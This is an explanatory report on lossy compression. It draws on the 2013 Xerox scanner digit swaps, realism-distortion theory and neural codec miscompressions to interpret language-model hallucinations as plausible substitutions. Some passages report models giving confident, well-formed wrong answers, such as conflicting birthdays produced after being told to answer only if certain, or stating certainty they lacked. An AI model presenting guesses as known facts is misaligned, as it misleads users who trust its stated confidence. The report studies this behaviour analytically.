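# Plausible substitution errors when language models act as lossy compressors of their training data

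## Lossy compression, language models and two kinds of error

Lossy compression stores data in fewer bits than exact recovery needs. Most photographs, songs and films are distributed this way, and people rarely notice the lost detail. But a program that rebuilds the file has to fill in what is missing, and it can make two kinds of error. It can leave a visible flaw, such as a smear where a number used to be, or it can insert something that looks clean but is wrong. Some Xerox scanners made the second kind of error because of a fault that was reported in 2013, replacing digits on a page with other, equally sharp digits.

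Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look a lot like the scanners', such as a false date in an otherwise faultless sentence. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, called these errors compression artifacts. How far the comparison holds depends on how its terms are defined, and some of them have several meanings.

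### A list in too few bits

A compression system has an encoder, which turns the original into a code (a string of bits), and a decoder, which turns the code back into the original or an approximation of it. Compression is lossless if the result always matches the original exactly. Zip files are lossless, and Chiang points out that most compression of text and computer programs is too, because one wrong character can be disastrous. Lossy compression produces only an approximation. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) describes the steps of a typical example, the common photo format JPEG. The encoder splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a mix of wave patterns, scales the strength of each pattern and rounds it to a whole number. The decoder reverses all of these steps except the rounding, which can't be undone.

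Suppose a list has 100 entries, each a digit from 0 to 9 chosen at random. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) uses ten-valued entries like these as a bare model of factual memory. Each entry takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the full list needs 333 bits. If the encoder has only 160 bits, it can produce about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ different codes for 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Vast numbers of lists must therefore share a code, and the decoder cannot determine which of them was encoded.

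Patterns in data make it easier to compress. In Chiang's example, a compressor could replace a file of a million sums with a short calculator program. Random digits have no pattern, and for practical purposes neither do phone numbers.

The encoder could use its 160 bits to store the first 48 entries exactly and drop the other 52. If the decoder fills the gaps with random digits, about five will be right, so about 47 of the 100 entries will be wrong. Alternatively, the encoder could record only whether each entry is low (0 to 2), middling (3 to 6) or high (7 to 9), which takes just under 159 bits for the whole list. The decoder then prints a 1, a 4 or an 8. This rounding gets about 70 entries wrong, but never by more than 2.

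Comparing the methods requires two quantities. The *rate* is the number of bits stored per item, roughly 1.6 in both cases. The *distortion* is the average difference between an original and its reconstruction, under a stated measure, and the choice of measure determines which method does better. Exact storage does better if we count wrong entries, getting 47% wrong against 70% for rounding. If we instead measure how far off the digits are, rounding has the smaller average error, 0.8 against 1.7. Rounding would be the sensible choice for room temperatures, but a near miss is worthless for a phone number and for most names and dates.

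If distortion means the share of wrong entries, call it D, information theory gives the lowest rate that can achieve it. For ten equally likely values, the formula that Wang and colleagues use becomes

R(D) = log₂ 10 − h(D) − D log₂ 9, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

Repairing the reconstruction would require a record of corrections, called a *residual*, that lists which entries are wrong, at h(D) bits per entry, and which of the nine other digits belongs in each, at log₂ 9 bits per wrong entry. A system that accepts the errors saves those bits. Perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per entry, and allowing one error in ten reduces this to 2.54. At zero bits the decoder can only guess, and it gets 90% wrong. At 1.6 bits the lowest possible error rate is about 28%, compared with 47% for exact storage. Only codes that treat very long lists as a single block come near that rate, and Yang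 and colleagues note that the general method for doing so quickly becomes unworkable on large data.

Whether a reader can see the errors depends on how the decoder fills the gaps. The decoder with 48 stored entries could print question marks in the other 52 places instead of random digits. The code and the loss would be the same, but the reader would know exactly what is missing. With random digits, the list looks perfect, and the reader can't tell the stored entries from the lucky guesses or the errors. If a question mark counts as a wrong entry, guessing also has lower distortion, with 47 wrong entries against 52, so a designer who optimizes for that measure will end up with the decoder that guesses.

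A decoder's output can look right without any stored information about the original. Blau and Michaeli (2019) point out in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* that a decoder could ignore its input and output random samples from the source. It would achieve perfect realism (how closely outputs as a group resemble genuine data) but very high distortion.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a *token probability* for everything that might come next. By the chain rule of probability, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point, these multiply to give the probability of a whole passage:

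P(x₁, …, xₘ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

The probabilities come from a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the model's *weights*, are set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's suggestions are close to random. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, across an enormous body of text, so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities.

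That stage is pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI (2023) explains that the GPT-4 base model, given a request to write a story about a princess, might extend the request with something like "about a princess who loves horses". Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the same two stages.

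To generate text, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can *sample*, which means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities. With sampling, the same question may get different answers.

After training, a language model no longer has access to the text it learned from. OpenAI stresses that its models keep no copies of their training data, but a model's weights can still encode information from that data, such as a phone number. Whether this makes the model a compressor of its training data in any strict sense takes some care to work out. If the user adds a search tool or pastes in a document, the model can also draw on text in the prompt. Without such a source the question is *closed-book*, and a correct date of birth has to come from the weights or a lucky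 guess.

### Which errors count as hallucinations

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

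Researchers also use "hallucination" for many other errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes *intrinsic* hallucination, which contradicts the supplied text. In its example, an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary says the FDA rejected it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also counts contradictions within a single answer as faithfulness hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction between hallucination, which is a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, and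 factuality, which needs an outside authority to judge it.

Forgotten training data is a poor explanation for a bad summary or a miscount when the text in question was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. They classify this as intrinsic hallucination, but it is an error of reasoning. Errors of reasoning and memory can overlap, because a chain of reasoning can go wrong at a misremembered fact. The sense of hallucination that matters for compression is narrower. It is a fluent, plausible but false statement by a model, and mainly a false statement of fact that the model makes without consulting a source.

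That definition requires a hallucination to be false. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative that counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, including a guess that happens to be true. A lucky guess adds no distortion, as with the five correct random digits in the list, so the definition that requires falsity fits the compression account better. However, under that definition a true answer may look more reliable than it is.

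Newer models still give false answers of this kind. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

### Visible degradation and plausible substitution

*Visible degradation* is an error that a competent reader can detect from the output alone, such as blur, noise or garbled text. *Plausible substitution* is an error that leaves the output well formed and of the right kind but different from the original, so the reader needs the original or some other outside knowledge to detect it.

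When a number on a scan is blurred, the reader may not know whether it was a 6 or an 8, but can see that something is missing and can probably rule out a 1. If the machine instead prints a clean 8 where the page had a 6, it has made a plausible substitution. The stored code may hold just as much information in this case as in the blurred one.

Text has its own version of noise. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is one of the invented errors in the paper by Kalai and colleagues, who remark that language models mostly avoid spelling mistakes. Anyone can see the damage in a garbled sentence like that without knowing what it replaced. (Text also has an honest kind of blur. The same paper contrasts the answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which gives up detail, makes the loss obvious and can still be true.)

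The fluent sentence with a wrong date is harder to classify. "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29", another of the paper's invented errors, has good grammar, a believable name and a date that exists in the calendar. Nothing in the sentence reveals the error, so it looks like a plausible substitution. But a substitution replaces an original, and a language model, unlike a scanner, may never have seen one. The wrong date replaced a correct one if the training text contained Merivale's birthday, and is an invention if it didn't. A reader can't tell from the sentence which has happened. Wang and colleagues base their whole theory on this distinction between facts that a learner saw but stored too coarsely and facts that it never saw.

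Context can also move an error from one class to the other. A wrong year of birth becomes visible damage if the year of death in the next sentence is earlier.

A wrong answer can be well formed without being confident. *Well formed* describes the output, such as a sharp 8 or a date that exists, while *confident* describes certainty, which can be stated or measured. Stated certainty is in the wording, such as "definitely" or "I think". Measured certainty comes from the token probabilities, or from asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. However, a token probability estimates how the text continues, which is not quite the probability that the resulting statement is true.

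The birthday answers show that a model's stated certainty can differ from its measured certainty. Every reply was a well-formed date, and since the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, every reply implied that it did. Yet the three attempts gave three different dates. Sampling helps to produce this effect because probability can be spread thinly over many dates while the reader sees only one. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure. A model can also hedge a false answer, and "I think it's 15 June, but I'm not certain" is as well formed as the date alone.

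Chiang argues that if an algorithm rebuilds text after 99% of the original is gone, we should expect much of the result to be fabricated. The list of digits shows a gap in that argument. Heavy loss guarantees that the decoder can't recover everything, but it doesn't explain why the decoder fills the gaps instead of printing question marks. This leaves three questions: when does a lossy system substitute plausible content instead of degrading visibly, are language models doing this when they state false facts, and how much hallucination does a shortage of memory explain?

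This report starts with the scanners, because their copies can be compared directly with the original pages, and the general theory of substitution and blur follows from them. It then explains the sense in which a language model compresses its training data, and discusses the wrong answers that models give about facts they have seen and false statements that passed as facts. Next, it covers experiments that cut the bit budget to show what fails first, and hallucinations with other causes, which limit how much compression can explain. Finally, it considers what repeated answers and confidence scores can detect, and which of the checks that would have caught the scanners' errors also work on a language model.

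## How scanners replaced digits with other digits

The faulty scans of 2013 came from Xerox's WorkCentre and ColorQube multifunction office printers. The PDF files with wrong digits stored page images in JBIG2, a 2001 standard for images made only of black and white pixels. Its method for compressing text explains both why the files were so small and why the wrong digits looked so good.

### One picture for many characters

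A page of text repeats the same few dozen shapes over and over. An encoder can save space by storing one picture of each shape and reusing it:

1. It groups the black pixels and cuts the text into patches, each usually the size of one character.
2. It compares each patch with the pictures in a *symbol dictionary*, which starts out empty.
3. If no picture is similar enough, it adds the patch to the dictionary as a new symbol.
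4. If a picture is similar enough, it drops the patch and stores only the symbol's number in the dictionary and the character's position on the page.

The decoder rebuilds the page by pasting the dictionary pictures at the recorded positions.

The saving is large. At a resolution of 200 dots per inch (dpi), a digit in 7-point Arial is about 14 pixels high and 9 wide, so its picture takes 126 bits at one bit per pixel. In a dictionary of 256 symbols, the symbol's number takes 8 bits, and the position takes a few more. (Real encoders compress all of these further.)

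Ink, paper and the scanner's sensor all add small irregularities, so two printed 8s rarely match pixel for pixel. If the encoder accepted only exact matches, it would find hardly any. It has to accept near matches, and someone has to decide how similar two shapes must be to count as a match.

*Pattern matching and substitution* discards the differences between each patch and its symbol, which makes it lossy. *Soft pattern matching* uses the same dictionary but also stores those differences as a residual. If the residual is complete, the decoder can restore every pixel. When the encoder matches a 6 to the picture of an 8, pattern matching and substitution leaves an 8 on the page, while soft pattern matching uses the residual to restore the 6 and only wastes a little space.

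A 6 and an 8 are easy to confuse in a picture 14 pixels high. The 6 is open at the upper right where the 8 is closed, and the 8 has a dent on the left where the 6 is smooth. These differences may amount to a dozen or so pixels, and two scans of the same digit can also differ by several. If the encoder's matching threshold is too strict, it fills its dictionary with near-duplicates and saves little space, but if the threshold is too loose, it merges different characters. *Is JBIG2 soon banned?*, an article by the software vendor PDF Tools, describes this threshold as a quality parameter and gives the same example of a 6 stored as a reference to an 8.

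When JBIG2 replaces a 6 with an 8, the decoder pastes in a picture of a real 8 from elsewhere in the document, so the font and the grain of the ink look right. Neither the encoder nor the decoder blends the two digits. Heavy JPEG compression leaves smears around letters, but a decoder that can only paste whole characters cannot produce a smear. Like the earlier decoder that could print only a 1, a 4 or an 8, it always produces a proper digit, even when the digit is wrong. Other methods, including some neural image codecs, can also produce clean but wrong digits, though the cause is unusually easy to follow in JBIG2.

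David Kriesel, the German computer scientist who made the Xerox fault public, suggested in *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause* that the risk of substitution is greatest when characters are about as large as the patches. A patch can then hold one or more whole characters, and the encoder can swap them together. This would explain why the machines altered small digits that were still readable.

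### A floor plan, a cost table and a page of small digits

On 24 July 2013, people at a company that used a WorkCentre 7535 scanned a construction plan and printed the result. The plan showed each room's floor area in a small box. According to Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, they noticed that the copy listed one room at about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it at 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one of the changes was from 21.11 to 14.13. A threshold that only confused 6 with 8 would not cause that change. It looks more like the scanner swapped several characters together.

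Three of the numbers in that part of the plan were wrong. Kriesel ruled out the obvious cause, a mistake by optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts pictures of text into characters. OCR was off, and the PDF contained only a picture. A scan saved as a TIFF instead showed the correct numbers.

Kriesel also scanned the plan on a second model, the WorkCentre 7556. The 7535 made the same errors every time, while the 7556 gave different wrong numbers in each of three runs. Kriesel doesn't explain the difference, but tiny variations between scans may have changed the result of close comparisons on the 7556 and not on the 7535. Someone who scanned the page twice on the 7556 would have seen that the numbers didn't match, but two scans on the 7535 would have agreed, making the wrong numbers seem correct.

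The next case was a table of costs, in which a 65 had become an 85. Such tables usually list their figures in ascending order, so the 85 was out of place. After Kriesel published the scan, readers pointed out that a 60 in the same table had become an 80. The scan was several weeks old by then, and he had missed this change even though he was looking for errors.

In both cases people found the error because it conflicted with something else on the page, such as the size of a room or the order of a column. Kurt Pfeifle, commenting on Xerox's blog, pointed out that these errors are harder to notice in numbers than in words. A wrong letter usually produces a misspelling, which readers can recognize from the rest of the sentence, but most numbers have no such context.

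Kriesel then made a test page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it on the 7535. To find the errors, he compared OCR output from the scan with the original numbers and checked the mismatches by eye, since OCR makes mistakes of its own. Many sixes had become eights. The false eights had the dent on the left that a 6 lacks, so they were complete images of an 8 rather than damaged sixes. The sixes around them were correct, so the machine could evidently capture and store a 6 in that size and font. A check of only a few sixes might therefore have missed the errors.

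The clearest sign of copying came from a later test on a WorkCentre 7545. In *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel showed groups of digits that seemed to be identical pixel by pixel. The scanned sheet was a print of an earlier scan and had picked up small flaws, so genuine scans of its digits should all have differed slightly, as other digits on the same page did.

### From one risky setting to all of them

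Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. The support staff he reached, by phone and on site, did not know it could happen. Some didn't believe it, though helpdesk staff got the same errors on their own machines. After a week without a solution, he published his findings, and within days people around the world wrote to him to say they had reproduced them.

Xerox, or at least its engineers, knew that the machines could substitute characters. The machines offered "normal", "higher" and "highest" quality settings. On 6 August a reader told Kriesel about a small notice beside "normal" in the machine's administration pages. Xerox principal engineer Francis Tse quoted it in the company's first public statement the same day: "text quality degradation and character substitution errors may occur with some originals". The roughly 300-page manual had similar warnings.

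At this stage Xerox described the substitutions as a known drawback of a deliberate choice. Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, replied to a comment on *Update on Scanning Issue* that the "normal" setting existed for uses such as storing large numbers of low-quality images for visual reference, or sending scans over slow connections. Xerox expected customers to scan business-critical numbers at the factory default, "higher", or something better. That defence is partly reasonable, because "normal" was not the default, and Kriesel accepted in *Conference call with Xerox* that somebody at the company using the scanners must have switched to it. But few people would guess that a setting called "normal" could change their numbers. The person at the scanner might also never see a notice that appears only in the administration pages, and Xerox's support staff seem not to have known about it.

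Kriesel reported in *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* that raising the quality setting on the 7535 drastically reduced the number of false digits but made scans harder to read. The "normal" setting had made scans look better than the machine's actual record of the page. On the reader's ColorQube, the higher setting made some characters illegible. Kriesel still thought this was an improvement, because a user who sees an illegible character knows to scan the page again.

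Xerox's assurances about the other settings grew stronger before they proved wrong. Tse had written that the company did "not normally see" substitutions at factory settings. On 7 August, Dastin told customers, "You will not see a character substitution issue" at those settings. The next day, a commenter reported substitutions on two models even at the highest quality. Xerox replied that it was confident these were something else, since true substitutions are identical down to the pixel.

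On 9 August Kriesel found apparently identical digits of that kind. He had used the "higher" setting at 300 dpi, above the 200 dpi minimum that Xerox gave for its factory settings. Tse confirmed that the settings were correct, and Xerox reproduced the errors on its own machines. Two days later, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, Kriesel reported false digits at the "highest" setting too. That evening in the United States, Dastin announced that a software bug was to blame. He wrote that the default and highest settings made substitution much less likely but did not rule it out.

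Substitution was a documented risk that Xerox had accepted in "normal" mode, but it was a defect in the other modes. By Kriesel's account the defect was eight years old, though Dastin's statements confirm only that it existed, not its age. Hundreds of thousands of machines may have had it.

Kriesel's three test files were 21 KB at "normal", 34 KB at "higher" and 67 KB at "highest". All three contained false digits, so more than tripling the file size did not remove the fault. If Dastin is right that the better settings made it rarer, the number of bits still had an effect. But some errors got through as long as the encoder could replace one patch with another and keep no record of the difference.

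How often this happened in ordinary offices is much less clear. In a Q&A dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) tied the problem to "stress documents", which combine features such as small type, stray pixels, poor legibility and repeated scanning. It said normal office documents were unlikely to be affected at factory settings. Kriesel's later tests partly fit this description, since the type was small and the page had already been scanned once. He allowed that flaws from the earlier scan might have contributed. He could usually find false digits on the first page he scanned, but a page packed with small numbers can't give an error rate for letters or invoices. However, the floor plan and the cost table were real working documents with legible numbers.

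Xerox said the fault affected only scans to digital files. Ordinary printing, copying and telephone faxing did not use JBIG2, nor did scans saved as TIFF files.

Xerox sent Kriesel a trial version of its patch, which he described on 19 August in *Xerox patch pretested*. The patch removed pattern matching from every mode. Kriesel found no more false digits, and digits of the same value again differed slightly from one another. Files became slightly larger. The strongest compression mode was still lossy, and a low-resolution scan now looked visibly poor in it, but Kriesel wrote that "at least you know the crappy numbers stem from the place on the original" where you expect them.

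The first patches came out on 22 August. They could not repair existing scans, because the old files held no residual from which to recover the original characters. Xerox had no central list of its customers, so Kriesel could not tell how many machines received the patches.

### Was the format to blame?

Tse's first statement described JBIG2 as a recognised industry standard with "inherent tradeoffs" at low resolution and quality, which suggests that the errors were inherent in the format. Kriesel disagreed. He argued that JBIG2 specifies how to decode a file into an image, but leaves the maker of the encoder to decide how to compress the image. An encoder can use JBIG2 without losing any information. He attributed the errors to a wrong setting during encoding, combined with the lack of the correction step that soft pattern matching would have provided.

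Kriesel had no access to Xerox's source code, so he inferred the details of that diagnosis. *Overview of JBIG*, from JPEG, the committee behind the standard, also describes the format differently, as specifying both encoder and decoder. But it lists both lossless and lossy compression among the format's uses, which supports Kriesel's main point that Xerox could have followed the standard without changing any digits. The patch also supports him, since it fixed the fault by changing how the machines encoded pages.

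Kriesel was harsher about the legal value of the scans. If a file reuses patches without a residual, nobody can prove from the file alone what was printed in those places, even if every digit is right. He called his own legal assessment amateurish, but the technical argument behind it is sound, and it mattered to archives and public offices that scan documents so they can throw the paper away.

### Rules for archives

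Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline for that practice, TR-03138. In *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, Johnson (2015), writing for the PDF Association, an industry body, reported that the guideline prohibited pattern matching and substitution, as well as soft pattern matching, from 16 March 2015. Johnson added that the Swiss coordinating agency for electronic archives had recently adopted a similar rule.

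The revised guideline, BSI (2017), allows both lossless and lossy compression in principle but forbids "symbol coding", its general term for the dictionary method. One reason for the ban is that a careless or faulty implementation can change a document's meaning, for example by swapping characters. The other is that even with a correct implementation, there is no reliable way to verify that the scan matches the original in content and appearance.

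The German rule therefore allows some loss of detail but bans methods that can replace one character with another. It is stricter than the Xerox fault alone would justify, because it also bans soft pattern matching, which restores the scanned image exactly when the residual is complete. PDF Tools concluded that the 2015 wording excluded all JBIG2, lossy or lossless, while Johnson thought that it still allowed JBIG2 without pattern matching. The BSI's 2020 checklist for auditors is less explicit and requires only a "suitable" compression method.

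Under its transfer guidance, *Appendix A*, the United States National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) refuses digitized records in PDF files saved with lossy compression, such as JPEG or JBIG2. It explains that such compression degrades the image, but doesn't mention swapped characters. As an exception, agencies may use JPEG 2000 compression at ratios of up to 20 to 1 if they test the results for flaws that "obscure or alter the information content". A separate rule for OCR is closer to the Xerox problem. NARA accepts PDFs with machine-read text only if the process has not substituted "generated or modified content" for the original image.

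## When reconstruction substitutes instead of blurring

Unlike the JBIG2 decoder in the Xerox machines, most image decoders can give any pixel any shade. If the compressed data doesn't determine whether a digit was a 6 or an 8, such a decoder can draw a grey smudge between the two or a sharp digit that may be wrong. Which one it draws depends largely on what the designers optimized, and information theory can quantify the choice.

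### The price of realism

Blau and Michaeli extended ordinary rate-distortion theory, which limits only distortion, by adding a limit on realism. Their rate-distortion-perception function is

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p, p̂) ≤ P.

Here X is the original and X̂ the reconstruction. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits of information the reconstruction gives about the original, and the minimum is taken over all ways of turning originals into reconstructions. The first constraint keeps the distortion, the average of Δ, at or below D. The second keeps the distance d between the distribution of originals, p, and the distribution of reconstructions, p̂, at or below P, so a smaller P requires more realism and P = 0 requires perfect realism. Without the second constraint, the function is the ordinary rate-distortion function.

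Blau and Michaeli proved that, for nearly any distortion measure, requiring perfect realism raises the rate, the distortion or both. Their proof considers a code of zero bits, which gives the decoder no information about the input. Such a decoder minimizes its average error by always producing the output that is closest, on average, to everything the source might produce. If the source varies, a realistic decoder must vary its outputs too, so some of them will have a higher average error.

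Suppose a source produces a 1 a tenth of the time and a 0 otherwise, and a decoder can print only 0s and 1s. If the decoder receives zero bits, the best it can do is always print 0, which is wrong 10% of the time. But that output contains no 1s, so a long stretch of it is easy to tell from the source. To look genuine, the decoder has to print a 1 a tenth of the time, in random places, because it has no information about where the 1s belong. It then prints a 1 in place of a 0 in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases and a 0 in place of a 1 in another 9%, so it is wrong 18% of the time. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, realistic output with an error rate of only 10% requires about 0.09 bits per symbol, roughly a fifth of the 0.47 bits that exact storage takes.

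The conflict is sharpest at low rates and disappears at zero distortion, since an exact copy is also perfectly realistic. It also disappears for some sources, such as the earlier list of random digits. Every digit is equally likely there, so a decoder with zero bits gets 90% of entries wrong whether it prints 7 every time or draws digits at random. If distortion is the share of wrong entries, making the output realistic doesn't increase distortion for such a list at any bit rate. (The theorem assumes that some answers are closer to the source on average than others, which isn't true here.) This is a problem for facts like phone numbers, because a system that only minimizes wrong answers can make its errors look real without making more of them.

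Image codecs, the programs that encode and decode pictures, often measure distortion as squared error, the squared difference in brightness averaged over the pixels. Suppose that, given the code, a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). A decoder that outputs mid-grey is off by 0.5 either way, for a squared error of 0.25. A decoder that picks black or white at random is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Grey therefore has the lower expected error, even though it is certainly wrong. Across a whole picture, the expected squared error is lowest when the decoder outputs the average of all the originals that fit the code, which usually looks blurred.

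Blau and Michaeli proved that the doubling in this example is a general limit. At a given rate, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. Their proof constructs a decoder that takes the blurred output of the best ordinary decoder and replaces it with a random draw from the genuine originals that could have led to that output. The draws resemble the source because they come from it. The squared error of this decoder is the sum of two equal parts, the spread of the true originals around the blurred average and the spread of the draws around the same average.

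Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* that requiring perfectly realistic output exactly doubles the lowest achievable squared error at a given bit rate. They also proved that an encoder that is optimal for a blurring decoder is also optimal for a perfectly realistic one. In their experiments, they trained an encoder for low squared error, froze it, and trained a separate decoder to produce realistic pictures from its codes. The same compressed file can therefore produce either a blur or a substitution, depending on the decoder.

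This theory defines realism for a whole population of outputs, which makes it hard to apply to a plausible substitution, a single output. For example, each 0 from the decoder that always prints 0 is a valid symbol. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, instead judge realism with a *critic*, a function that scores how atypical an output or batch of outputs is. High scores must be rare for genuine data, so at most one genuine item in 2ᵏ may score k or more. One of their critics measures the longest run of 1s in a sequence of bits that is supposed to be random. It can catch sequences that people made up, because people make the runs too short.

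Hamdi and colleagues proved that, for long sequences, a code can satisfy every computable critic without raising the rate or distortion above what R(D, 0) requires. A decoder that always gives the same output for the same compressed input can be just as convincing as one that draws at random, unless the critic is given impractically large batches.

### Clean digits from two bits

Blau and Michaeli also tested the tradeoff on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, by training 98 pairs of encoders and decoders. Each encoder reduced a picture to a few numbers and rounded each number to one of a few levels. The lowest rate used two numbers with two levels each, for 2 bits, or four possible codes. Training minimized the distortion plus λ times the distance between the outputs as a group and genuine digits. A separate network estimated this distance by learning to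 tell the two groups apart. Raising λ from zero, where only distortion counted, put more weight on realism. The decoder also received random noise, so it could draw many different pictures from one code.

At 2 bits, the encoder-decoder pair trained only to minimize distortion produced four blurred shapes, one for each code. The pairs also trained for realism produced clean, varied digits, but most of these were not the digit in the original. Any decoder that always draws a definite digit would have this problem, because four codes can't identify ten kinds of digit. It could be right at most about 40% of the time. The blurred images were closer to the originals on average, and their blur was a visible sign of error.

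Blau and Michaeli repeated the experiment with a more meaningful distortion measure, which also compared how a network trained to recognize digits represented the two pictures. The low-distortion outputs looked somewhat better, but forcing them to look real still increased the distortion.

### Photographs that change their meaning

A *neural codec* replaces the fixed wave patterns of JPEG with trained networks. *CADC* (2026), which presents one, explains that codecs trained for pixel accuracy blur fine detail at very low bitrates, while newer ones use generative models to synthesize realistic detail. These models include generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a network trained to detect fakes, and diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step.

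In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) gave the name *miscompression* to a compression error that changes the meaning of an image or a detail in it. An error counts if a person would describe the detail differently. They ran photographs from three standard collections through five neural codecs and inspected the reconstructions of 552 images by eye.

One photograph contained the number 2264-7668 in small print. HiFiC, a codec with a GAN as its decoder, changed it to a legible 2254-7664, and Google's text recognition software read the same wrong number. When Hofer and Böhme saved the photograph as a JPEG of the same size as the HiFiC file, about 158 KB, the digits were hard to read and obviously damaged, so a careful reader would not have relied on them.

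Other changes did not involve text. A lit watch appeared to be switched off, a cross vanished from a church tower, and green arrows on a traffic light became round green lights, which mean something different to drivers. Among the text errors, an 8 on a camera lens became a 6. CDC, a codec based on a diffusion model, was more likely to destroy text visibly, which is safer because illegible text can't be mistaken for the correct text. But CDC also produced the traffic light error, and changing its random noise did not eliminate its miscompressions.

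These cases show that the errors exist, but a search for examples can't establish how common they are. Hofer and Böhme (2025), in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, therefore had three trained labelers compare originals with reconstructions over ten months. They marked 18,019 miscompressions, ignoring any change that a viewer would expect from visible damage in that part of the picture, so most of what they marked would count as plausible substitution.

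Their six codecs included JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025 (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025, *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*). Like JBIG2, the standard specifies how to decode a file but leaves much of the encoder open. The table gives the share of images in which the labelers found at least one miscompression.

| Codec | Approach | About 0.25 bits per pixel | About 0.75 bits per pixel |
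|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, version 1 | Low squared error | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior, version 2 | High structural similarity | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| STF | Low squared error | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| HiFiC | GAN decoder | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| CDC | Diffusion decoder | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI | Reference software of the standard | 64.5% | 16.5% |

The table doesn't rank the codecs, because they missed the target rates by different amounts and most of them processed only half of the images. The shares are also too high for photographs in general, because the researchers first removed 912 pictures that were unlikely to show the problem. When all three labelers examined the same two batches of images, they agreed in only 58% of cases on whether an image contained a miscompression.

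Still, every codec did much better with more bits, and none reached zero. The codecs trained for low squared error gave more surprising results, since the theory predicts that they should blur. Hofer and Böhme suggest that version 1 of Hyperprior may have done so well at the higher rate because its decoder has no generative part, though they add that its bit rate might explain this instead. STF makes the first explanation less convincing, because it was also trained for low squared error and had the highest share of all at the higher rate.

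A likely reason is that an average can look natural. If the code can't record whether a tiny figure is standing on a lawn, the average of all the pictures that fit the code is nearly all grass, and the figure disappears without leaving a smudge. Averaging visibly blurs a large, sharp shape such as a printed digit, so viewers can tell that detail is missing, but it can hide a small object completely.

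*JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger set of 46,440 JPEG AI errors. Software searched for damage to text, colours, edges and textures that appeared with JPEG AI but not with a traditional codec. Paid online participants then checked the results. The set includes damage that anyone can see, so not all of the errors are substitutions.

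Hofer's dissertation, *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (2026), reports that miscompressions typically cover around 0.1% of an image's pixels and often can't be reliably detected from the reconstruction alone. Even a comparison with the original can mislead. In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) showed 115 students pairs of pictures, each an original beside the version that someone else had supposedly received. On a six-point scale, the students rated deliberate editing about one step more likely as the cause when the difference was a miscompression, and about one step less likely when it was ordinary JPEG damage. The participants were computer science undergraduates and the researchers chose the pictures by hand, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people or images. But the students evidently recognized JPEG damage as an accident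 of processing, while a change without visible artifacts gave them no such clue.

### Five conditions for substitution

The scanners, the digit experiment and the neural codecs suggest five conditions that make plausible substitution likely:

1. The code has too few bits to determine the detail.
2. The decoder can produce only valid symbols, or its training rewards realism.
3. The distortion measure gives little weight to meaning.
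4. The file holds no residual that could correct the result.
5. The decoder has no way to mark a gap.

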